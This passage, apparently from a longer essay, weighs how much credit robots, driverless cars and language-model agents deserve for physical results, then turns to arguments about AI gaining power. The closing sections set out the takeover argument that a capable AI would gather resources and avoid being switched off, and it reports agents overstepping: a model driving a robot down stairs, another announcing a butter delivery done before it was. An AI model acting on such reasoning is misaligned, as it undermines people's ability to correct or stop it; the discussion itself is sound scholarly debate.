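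High scores in many unfamiliar rooms show that a robot uses its cameras to find things, because no single recorded path to the sink would work in several kitchens. They also support a forecast about the next home, but for that forecast the number of homes matters more than the number of attempts. If researchers chose three homes at random, a robot that works in only 37 percent of homes would succeed in all three one time in 20. They would need 59 homes in a row without a failure to rule out, with the same confidence, a robot that works in only 95 percent of homes. The forecast also covers only chores similar to those tested, and the chores that Black and colleagues scored in the three homes were all in π0.5's training data.

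Success at new tasks is the best evidence of intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, because it suggests that the robot can reach goals its developers didn't prepare it for. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press and scoop rice into a cooker, although they had collected no recordings of robots doing either. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes the "first signs" of recombining skills to solve new problems, which seems fair. But Ai and colleagues admit that their training data are so broad that they can't easily say how new their test instructions were.

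An observer also needs to know how much of the solution came from people, which may not be clear from watching the robot succeed. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early experiment with an air fryer in which π0.7 succeeded 5 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 95 percent after the team spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions.

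## Driverless cars and their human helpers

π0.7 owed part of its success with the air fryer to the people who reworded its instructions. Driverless cars raise the same question of credit, and they have a much longer record. The third premise of the argument for intelligence is that the system itself does the work. A car that carries a passenger across San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat seems to satisfy it, but people in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines answer questions that the car sends them on the way.

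### What the car decides and what its helpers supply

The car belongs to Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens the remote staff to a friend a quiz contestant can phone for help. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the onboard software handles all steering, braking and collision avoidance. It sends the staff a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could proceed with confidence, and keeps making decisions while it waits. In the vast majority of cases, the letter says, the car resolves the situation before anyone answers.

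An exchange with a remote agent usually lasts seconds. For the simplest requests, the agent checks whether the car is clean or has anyone in it, and for harder ones, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. The car can refuse a suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, it delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Waymo's agents can't drive the car, although a few could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo had used this tool only in training.

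Remote staff may also take over after an accident. When a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Remote helpers can also make things worse. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems justified for this kind of question. A car can check a suggested path against its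 sensor data, but this car sent its question because its reading of that data was uncertain.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars get help. Markey's office asked seven companies, and all seven refused to say. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough information to estimate a rough upper limit on help per ride. It reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 hours of agent time a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, which rules out continuous remote driving on most rides. But if each answer took 15 seconds, the agents would have time for seven answers per ride, so help could be either rare or frequent.

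### Crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

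The last row amounts to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes nationally that are never reported to the police. That estimate may be wrong for these cities, but the adjustment explains only a little of the gap. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver may be smaller.

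The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged which of the companies' reported incidents an ordinary person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers overall, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. The total was only 64 crashes, so the figures for single cities are uncertain. Still, researchers using two different methods have found that the cars crash much less often than people do.

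The onboard system is probably the main reason driverless cars avoid crashes. According to Waymo, remote agents don't help with avoiding collisions in real time, and an exchange that takes seconds would be too slow for that anyway. But a car can also avoid crashes by stopping and waiting for advice, and crash rates don't measure the problems that waiting causes for other people.

### The San Francisco power cut

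When a traffic light has lost power, Waymo's cars treat the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote agent before they go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections, adding to the traffic jams.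 At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

Even a slight overload can cause long waits. If 110 requests arrive each minute and agents can answer only 100, then after half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes three minutes to reach an agent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that managing such a queue poorly can make delays spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have to free the cars in a particular order.

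Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the remaining cars. The total counts stops, about two per car, though SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both described it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. It also includes some stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how often dark traffic lights stopped the cars.

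One or more of the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KQED reported that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. It didn't say how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed, so the number doesn't show what the cars could have done alone. Its repairs are better evidence, because Waymo can now reduce the cars' requests by marking a region as blacked out, which gives them context. If one message about a whole region can replace many separate answers, then the agents were mostly supplying background information and permission, and the cars already had much of the driving skill.

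That distinction makes little difference to a passenger in a stationary car. On the standard scale of automation, a level 4 car needs no human supervision under certain conditions, while a level 3 car needs a person ready to step in on request. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Cars also get stuck when there is no power cut. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the parking area for the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026.

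Better data on stops would help show how much the cars depend on people. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* requires operators with more than 300 passenger trips a quarter to report when their cars stand still but should be moving. But Waymo normally treats its figures as confidential, though it made an exception for the power cut.

### A person's skill in a robot's body

Remote help goes much further in teleoperation, where a person controls a robot at a distance. Tesla told Markey that its staff may, as a last resort, drive its robotaxis remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The control can be harder to notice with humanoid robots. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped operate them remotely. A guest who didn't know this could easily have credited the robots with the operators' conversation and dexterity.

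People supply very different amounts of information in the two cases. π0.5 sets at least 18 quantities 50 times a second, so a person who fully controls a robot of that kind supplies at least 900 numbers a second through their movements. The agent in Austin supplied one yes-or-no answer, which is at most 1 bit. Yet that answer decided whether the car passed the school bus, so a helper who supplies little information may still determine the result.

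Teleoperation also produces much of the training data for robots. When a person guides a robot's arms to fold a shirt, the person is doing the folding. If a policy trained on the recording later folds a different shirt, the person's skill has contributed, but nobody is choosing the robot's movements.

### Dividing the credit

Yudkowsky touched on this difference in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Deep Blue's programmers only had to build it once, but the machine had to search for good moves in every game it played. The programmers' achievement therefore doesn't negate the machine's.

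Waymo's designers decided once how a car should treat a dark traffic light. The program then had to apply their rule at thousands of intersections, each with different cars and pedestrians. The training data and map also predate a ride. During the ride, the car relies on other drivers to follow road rules, because a four-way stop works only if they take their turns.

A human taxi driver has also had teachers, carries a map and relies on the same rules, and passengers still credit the driver with the driving. Waymo's program can likewise be credited with its driving, despite its designers, data and map. Help from remote staff is different, because they make judgements during the ride that a taxi driver would make alone. If a staff member works out the path around a fallen tree, that part of the journey is evidence of the staff member's intelligence, even though the car does the steering.

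This rule does not hold if the designers foresaw the exact situation and wrote the response to it, as Block's programmers did for every movement in their table. The more a situation differs from anything the designers prepared for, the more of the credit belongs to the program.

### Removing one contributor at a time

A removal test makes some of these judgements measurable. Testers take away one contributor, leave everything else in place and record how many rides the system still completes. All figures in this table are invented.

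| What the testers remove | Rides completed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 | – |
| The driving program | 0 | 98 |
| The training data, so the program is untrained | 0 | 98 |
| Other drivers' obedience to road rules | 40 | 58 |
| The map | 70 | 28 |
| Remote staff | 96 | 2 |
| Roadside crews | 96 | 2 |
| The designers, for one day | 98 | 0 |
| Remote staff and roadside crews together | 88 | 10 |

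The drops from the seven single removals add up to 286 points, almost three times the 98 points available to divide. The program and the training data are useless without each other, so removing either one loses the same 98 points, and the total counts them twice. Single removals understate the combined effect of remote staff and roadside crews, because each can rescue most of the cars that the other would have rescued. Removing either group lowers the score by only 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 10.

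The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit into shares that add up to the total. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average improvement it makes. If everything is in place except the remote staff and roadside crews, whichever is added first raises the score from 88 to 96, and the second raises it to 98. Each gets the average of 8 and 2, which is 5, and the two shares add up to 10. Applied to the program and its training data alone, the same rule gives each 49 points, although only the program makes decisions during the ride. The shares therefore don't show which of the two predicted anything.

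A large drop also doesn't show that a contributor steers the car. Removing the wheels would end every ride, just as removing a person's liver would end their earnings. The designers' row has the reverse problem, since sending them home for a day wouldn't reduce the number of rides, but the car wouldn't exist without their earlier work.

The test is most useful for measuring the contribution of people who act during the task. A fully teleoperated robot that serves drinks stops as soon as testers cut its link to the operator, because any skill it displayed was the operator's. For a driverless car, testers would need to repeat the test under unusual conditions, because losing remote staff might lower the car's score by 2 points on an ordinary day and by 40 in a power cut.

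They would also have to choose how to remove the remote staff. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, says that if nobody answers a request, its truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, but it attributes the stalls in San Francisco to slow answers, not lost connections. A tester who cut the connection might therefore see a car pull over, and not learn that the same car would wait in the road if the answer were slow.

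## Language models that run robots and laboratories

A driverless car's own program turns the wheel, though remote staff sometimes advise it. A language model only produces text, which has a physical effect when a machine or a person acts on it. Somebody else usually owns the machine or employs the person, so the information, skill, money and permission behind that effect may all come from different sources.

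### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, asked eight of its researchers to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots. The company randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four without it (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Each team first steered its dog with the manufacturer's controller. Next, the team had to connect a laptop to the dog, get data from the camera and the lidar (a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light), and write a program for steering. Finally, the dog had to find and fetch the ball with nobody steering it.

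The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog and its sensors, because there are several ways to do this and some of the advice online is wrong. The other team gave up on the easiest method too early and stayed stuck until the organisers gave it a hint.

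Claude didn't speed up everything. Once the team without Claude had a video connection, it wrote its steering program faster than the other team and was also quicker to work out how to track the dog's position. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. There were only two teams, so part of the difference in speed could be due to who was on each.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. The model available in August 2025 had failed to connect to the dog when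 it worked alone.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but didn't control it well enough. People using the controller had controlled the ball by watching it drift and adjusting their next move. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that did fetch the ball, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

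Claude acted on the beach ball indirectly, by writing code that the laptop ran to send the dog commands such as a walking speed. The dog's built-in software turned those commands into leg movements, so its ability to walk came from the manufacturer. Anthropic supplied the dog, a model that costs $16,900 according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*.

The dog was also dangerous because it carried out unsafe commands. In the first phase, the team with Claude told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the dog and switch it off.

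### Passing the butter

A household robot often has one program that plans and another, the robot policy, that produces the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning. The researchers, who work at Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI agents in real settings, chose a robot simple enough to need no robot policy. It has wheels, a camera, a lidar and a tray, but no arms. Its standard software makes maps, plans paths and avoids obstacles.

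The language model receives camera images and a map, and picks one command at a time for the robot. It can drive a certain distance, rotate, go to a point on the map, take a photo, wait, or exchange messages with people. The overall job is to bring someone butter. Six models made five attempts at each of six tasks, and three people steered the same robot with the same commands.

| Task | Best model (%) | Average of six models (%) | People (%) |
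|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| Say which package contains butter | 80 | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 10 | 67 |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 27 | 100 |

The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, or 40 percent, while people succeeded in 95 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 had 11 successes, so the difference between the two models could easily be luck, but the gap between models and people is much too large to be.

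The models made both social and spatial mistakes. Grok 4, a model from xAI, announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right bag as a likely match, turned the robot to get a better view, lost sight of the packages and ended the search. On the way to the kitchen, models picked points in a straight line towards it without accounting for the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60 percent on that task to luck, because failed moves happened to make the robot drift around the corner.

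During testing, a model also drove the robot down some stairs. Telling the model that the robot had wheels made it avoid stairs, but it sometimes still drove off the edge while moving closer to photograph them as a warning.

Butter-Bench is useful for judging intelligence from results because it compares models with people. Both used the same robot, so better motors can't explain why people scored higher. But people had other advantages, such as a lifetime of experience walking through buildings and waiting for others to answer.

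All these scores are for models from 2025. One of them, Gemini ER 1.5, had extra training for robotics but scored only 27 percent. Its successor has the same role, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes how developers can let it use robot policies and navigation software as tools. Opus 4.7's speed with the robot dog suggests that newer models are far better at using unfamiliar equipment. But the dog's tasks didn't involve waiting for a user or noticing that the user had left, which the 2025 models were worst at.

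### A laboratory that followed GPT-5's recipes

OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 the use of much more capable equipment, a cloud laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and that people operate remotely through software. The two companies used GPT-5 and the laboratory to look for a cheaper way of making proteins.

A mixture of DNA, various chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-up cells) can make proteins without living cells. The best proportions are hard to find because the ingredients affect one another. The test protein glows green, so measuring its brightness with an instrument shows how much has formed.

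Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, explain how a laboratory made a protein from GPT-5's written instructions. GPT-5 wrote recipes for mixtures that went into plastic plates with 384 small wells each. A plate held 78 different mixtures, each in four wells, and comparison samples in the other wells. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out, and other software converted the rest into instructions for the machines. Robot arms and a track carried the plates between instruments that dispensed the liquids, kept the mixtures at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured their glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed more plates.

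GPT-5 designed 480 plates in six rounds over six months. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures on them, although their round-by-round figures add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, apparently the total for the whole project. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well.

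The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with 2.39. The $698 comes from the earlier team's publication, not from a side-by-side test, so differences between the laboratories may explain part of the gap. Ginkgo's staff measured the yield of 3.04 grams per litre by hand, in small tubes. In the 384-well plates that the machines used, the same recipe yielded only 0.29 grams per litre, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier one.

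Some of the saving also came from Ginkgo's standard procedure, which GPT-5 didn't choose. The procedure gave every well 25 percent lysate, compared with 30 percent in the earlier recipe, and used about 40 percent less DNA. Lysate and DNA account for more than 90 percent of the earlier recipe's cost. The published costs imply that these two reductions produced roughly 40 to 50 percent of the saving, depending on whether one counts them before or after the rise in yield. GPT-5 may deserve more credit than this suggests, because using less lysate and DNA could have lowered the yield if the other ingredients had stayed the same.

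Ginkgo's staff also wrote the machines' procedures, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that identical mixtures gave very different results, staff changed several solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data and the earlier team's paper. Performance jumped in the next round, but with so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Repeating the round with one change removed would have helped to isolate that change's effect.

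Automated laboratories have also produced good results with much narrower programs. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* describes a system that found enzymes able to withstand temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the originals could, without prior knowledge of the enzymes' structure or how they worked. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) automated the search for better mixtures for protein synthesis with active learning, which picks the experiments likely to be most informative. A cheaper protein is therefore weak evidence that whatever system chose the mixture has general intelligence.

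GPT-5's notes are better evidence. In them, GPT-5 identified one group of expensive ingredients as a main cost and suggested cheaper substitutes, with reasons. Several of the substitutes were essential to the earlier team's recipe, which GPT-5 had not yet received. That team published its paper six days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the recipe in training. It may have combined older findings, as a human chemist would, but it still predicted what certain changes would do before anyone in the project tried them, as the fourth premise of the argument for intelligence requires.

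The model also had plenty of time in the laboratory. *Physical AI* defines its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback, and includes scientific experiments among the applications. Feedback from a rolling ball is useful only if the next correction comes quickly, whereas a laboratory plate takes most of a day. This may be part of why a language model could improve a chemical recipe before any could write a program to fetch a ball.

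### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude language models, in charge of a shop. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the building, according to Blooloop. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Its tools included a company credit card, a phone, email and security cameras, according to AI Directory.

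Luna chose the goods, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. They are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reports. Luna sends them instructions on Slack, according to Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. Luna's written instructions therefore have physical effects through the people who carry them out.

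The owners decided to open a shop and set its location, budget and purpose. Within those limits, Luna showed initiative. According to Andon Labs, it hired staff because it needed them, without being told to.

Luna showed less initiative in managing the shop's workers. In August 2026, one was fired after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and someone had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey also writes that the experiment highlights how AI agents struggle to act without direct prompts.

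Luna certainly had physical influence, because it turned an empty building into a shop full of goods. There is less evidence that it steered the shop toward its goal, which was a profit. Early on, Luna made mistakes in the staff schedule and ordered large amounts of unnecessary stock, including the candles in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The founders reported about $15,000 spent on stock and $2,000 in sales, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*.

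Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Many new shops lose money at first, so judging Luna fairly would require comparing it with a human manager who started with the same building and budget.

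### Does influence through others count as much?

The following table shows who supplied what in the four cases. For the robot dog, it describes the second phase.

| Case | Information | Skill | Money | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog | Researcher set the tasks; Claude found out how to connect | Claude wrote the code; the dog's software did the walking | Anthropic | Researcher approved commands |
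| Butter robot | Users made requests and answered questions; the model chose where to go | The robot's software planned paths and avoided obstacles | Andon Labs | Testers fixed the set of commands |
| Laboratory | GPT-5 wrote recipes, later with the help of published research | Machines mixed and measured; staff prepared ingredients and procedures | OpenAI and Ginkgo | Checking program screened designs; staff decided what to buy |
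| Shop | Luna chose goods, prices and staff | Workers stocked shelves and served customers | Andon Labs | Andon Labs signed the lease and carried out the dismissal |

The language model did not supply the money or the permission in any of the four cases, which is a reason to doubt how much it could do alone. But human employees also spend their employer's money and need approval, and they are not usually considered less intelligent for it.

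One can argue that a system deserves as much credit for what it does through others as for what it does with its own motors, though some people would give it less. On McCarthy's definition, the strength of an arm is not part of its owner's intelligence, so it shouldn't matter whether the arm belongs to the system, a laboratory or a shop assistant. An architect gets credit for the design of a house without laying a brick. Likewise, the quality of GPT-5's recipe doesn't depend on whether its own robot or a technician in Boston mixes it.

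The best argument on the other side is that people do more than motors do. A motor carries out any command, good or bad, which is how the robot dog nearly hit a table. A shop assistant whose manager asks for candles in front of the fire exit will probably put them somewhere else, and the shop then looks better run than it would if the assistant had obeyed. Similarly, a rich client with no sense of design can get a beautiful house by hiring a good architect. People can also refuse, so a system that works through them has influence only as long as they cooperate.

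Both arguments are right, but about different things. Results achieved through others should count in full as physical influence, because the shelves are just as full whoever stacked them, but they should count less as evidence of intelligence to the extent that the helpers made the decisions. Whether the helpers are machines or people matters much less. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review, notes that technicians in cloud laboratories do some tasks by hand "in as standardized and robot-like a fashion as possible". A technician who works like that adds little to the recipe, whereas the robot dog's walking software decides a great deal, since it works out how to move every leg.

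GPT-5 left few of the chemical decisions to its helpers. Its cheapest recipe specifies about 15 ingredients besides lysate and DNA, so a plate of 78 such recipes requires nearly 1,200 specified quantities. The machines dispensed those quantities unchanged. GPT-5 should get as much credit for its choices as if it had done the pipetting itself, but no credit for the lysate. When Luna sends a message to restock the shelves, the person who reads it has far more left to decide. Luna's own contribution is choosing what to order and whom to hire, and noticing poor work, and its record on these is mixed.

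Testers could measure such contributions by keeping the equipment and helpers the same and changing who gives the instructions, as Sharrock and colleagues did when they let people steer the butter robot. In the laboratory, they could give GPT-5, an active-learning program and a random recipe generator the same number of plates. In the shop, they could have an experienced manager take over with the same staff and budget.

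They could also keep the instructions and change the workers. If Luna's shop did much worse with workers who followed every message literally, the difference would show how much the original workers had been using their own judgement.

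## From a clever machine to a powerful one

Luna's influence over its shop depended on what Andon Labs allowed. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems the goals that people intend, worry about a future system that people could not overrule so easily. Such a system might have no body, only a network connection, but be far better than any person at forecasting, designing and planning. People who judge intelligence by results infer it from influence, whereas these researchers start with the system's intelligence and infer that it could gain influence. The second inference can fail even if the first is sound. Most fit runners never win a marathon, even though winning one shows that a runner is fit.

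### Skill without shared goals

The argument that such a machine would be dangerous starts from the point that goals, unlike forecasts, don't converge as skill improves. A machine could therefore become extremely good at reaching a goal that people don't share. Money, materials, computers and freedom to act help with almost any goal, and people control most of them. People could also switch the machine off, which would usually stop it from reaching its goal. A good planner would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid interference, whatever its goal. If it were also much better than people at getting results, the future would probably suit its goal rather than theirs.

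None of this assumes that the machine is conscious, hates anyone or enjoys power. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) contrasts a rational agent with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago. Enrico Fermi's team controlled the reactor in 1942 with rods that absorbed neutrons, and the bricks did nothing to push the rods back out. A rational agent looks for a way around any obstacle unless its own preferences forbid that. Yudkowsky adds that great power in an AI would be good or bad depending strictly on its goals.

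Some critics expect developers to succeed in giving AI the intended goals, or doubt that trained systems will pursue any goal so consistently. Others deny that intelligence, however great, is enough to gain control of resources. Their objection requires a definition of power that doesn't already include intelligence. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* adopts a common one, on which power is roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, as money does. The paper mostly sets aside how bad it would be for people to lose power to AI, and whether that loss might sometimes be desirable.

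### Hanson's objection about wealth

In a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand. Suppose a billionaire wants a particular Vermeer and buys it. If each of eight billion people had been equally likely to end up with the painting, the purchase scores 33 bits, while a much cleverer collector who can't afford it scores zero.

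One reader answered that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. That is true of phones, but the billionaire needed only a seller who accepted the money, not someone to solve a hard problem. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence could equally well define power. To measure intelligence with it, people would first have to exclude money and nuclear warheads.

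Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is efficient optimization, so an observer has to account for the resources used. A reader turned this into a thought experiment in which two programs get the same computers, tools and robots, and the one that gets more done is the more intelligent. If the programs are instead identical copies with different equipment, any difference in their results comes from power.

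This separates the two ideas well, but it is hard to apply to machines with different kinds of resources. The same discussion compared a new superintelligent AI that can only talk to people with a person who has powerful weapons. Which has the better resources depends on the situation and on how clever each is, which is what the comparison was supposed to measure. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* added that something is a resource only if the agent could have used it for another goal. Efficiency therefore matters for intermediate goals, but an agent has no reason to conserve resources when pursuing its ultimate goal, because it has no other goal to use them for.

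Safety depends on an AI's total influence, not its influence per unit of resources. A wasteful AI with a thousand factories could do more harm than an efficient one on a phone. Dividing by resources also weakens the inference from intelligence to influence, because a system with few resources can then count as extremely intelligent while having almost no influence. The alignment argument therefore also needs the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system could acquire the resources it lacks.

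### Why physicists don't run the world

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Political leaders have power because many people regard their authority as legitimate and cooperate with them, while physicists, who are better at abstract reasoning, don't run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

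Lucas Klein, commenting on Patel's post, asked whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Klein was arguing that intelligence can contribute a great deal to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. A calculation supports this. Suppose intelligence and power both follow bell curves across eight billion people, with a correlation of 0.4 (an invented figure). The most powerful person would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average in power, but their expected intelligence would be only 0.4 × 6.3, or 2.5, standard deviations above average. That is an IQ of about 138, which more than 40 million people would exceed. Patel's example of leaders therefore doesn't rule out intelligence being a substantial help.

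In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to human power. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that people and organisations will keep control, and that more and more human work will consist of directing AI (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

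Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the alignment argument about whether a more capable AI system has to become a more powerful one. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence think greater capability almost inevitably leads to greater power, so they look for ways to keep control of the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can prevent that through institutions, incentives and regulation. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, explains that they also expect there to be time for this, because they distinguish new AI methods from the applications companies build on them and from people's adoption of those applications.

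One reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor's own example supports the other side. Tools gave people power over the planet, but people have tools because they were clever enough to invent them, and chimpanzees were not, so over a long enough period capability did turn into power. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this took thousands of generations of people who trusted and taught one another. Klein's comment suggests that an AI might not need so long, because it can copy itself and share memories between copies, which already makes a single AI a collective. Another commenter imagined thousands of nearly identical copies with a common goal. At least among themselves, they would have the cooperation that Patel says power requires.

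A more immediate reply is that people may hand power over. Andon Labs put Luna in charge of a shop without any pressure from Luna. If companies with AI managers earn more, their competitors will have a reason to copy them. Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, so AI could gain a great deal of power even if no single machine ever outwits humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability differs from power and that people can withhold power from capable machines, but this doesn't establish whether people will do so when it costs them money.

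### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Even with plenty of resources, a machine might run into physical limits. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that on some tasks nothing could do much better than people. Tic-tac-toe is one, because people already play it perfectly. Other tasks are so hard that even unlimited thinking would hardly help. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* had noticed that games differ in the same way. Intelligence has no effect in fair roulette, a slight effect in blackjack and an enormous one in chess.

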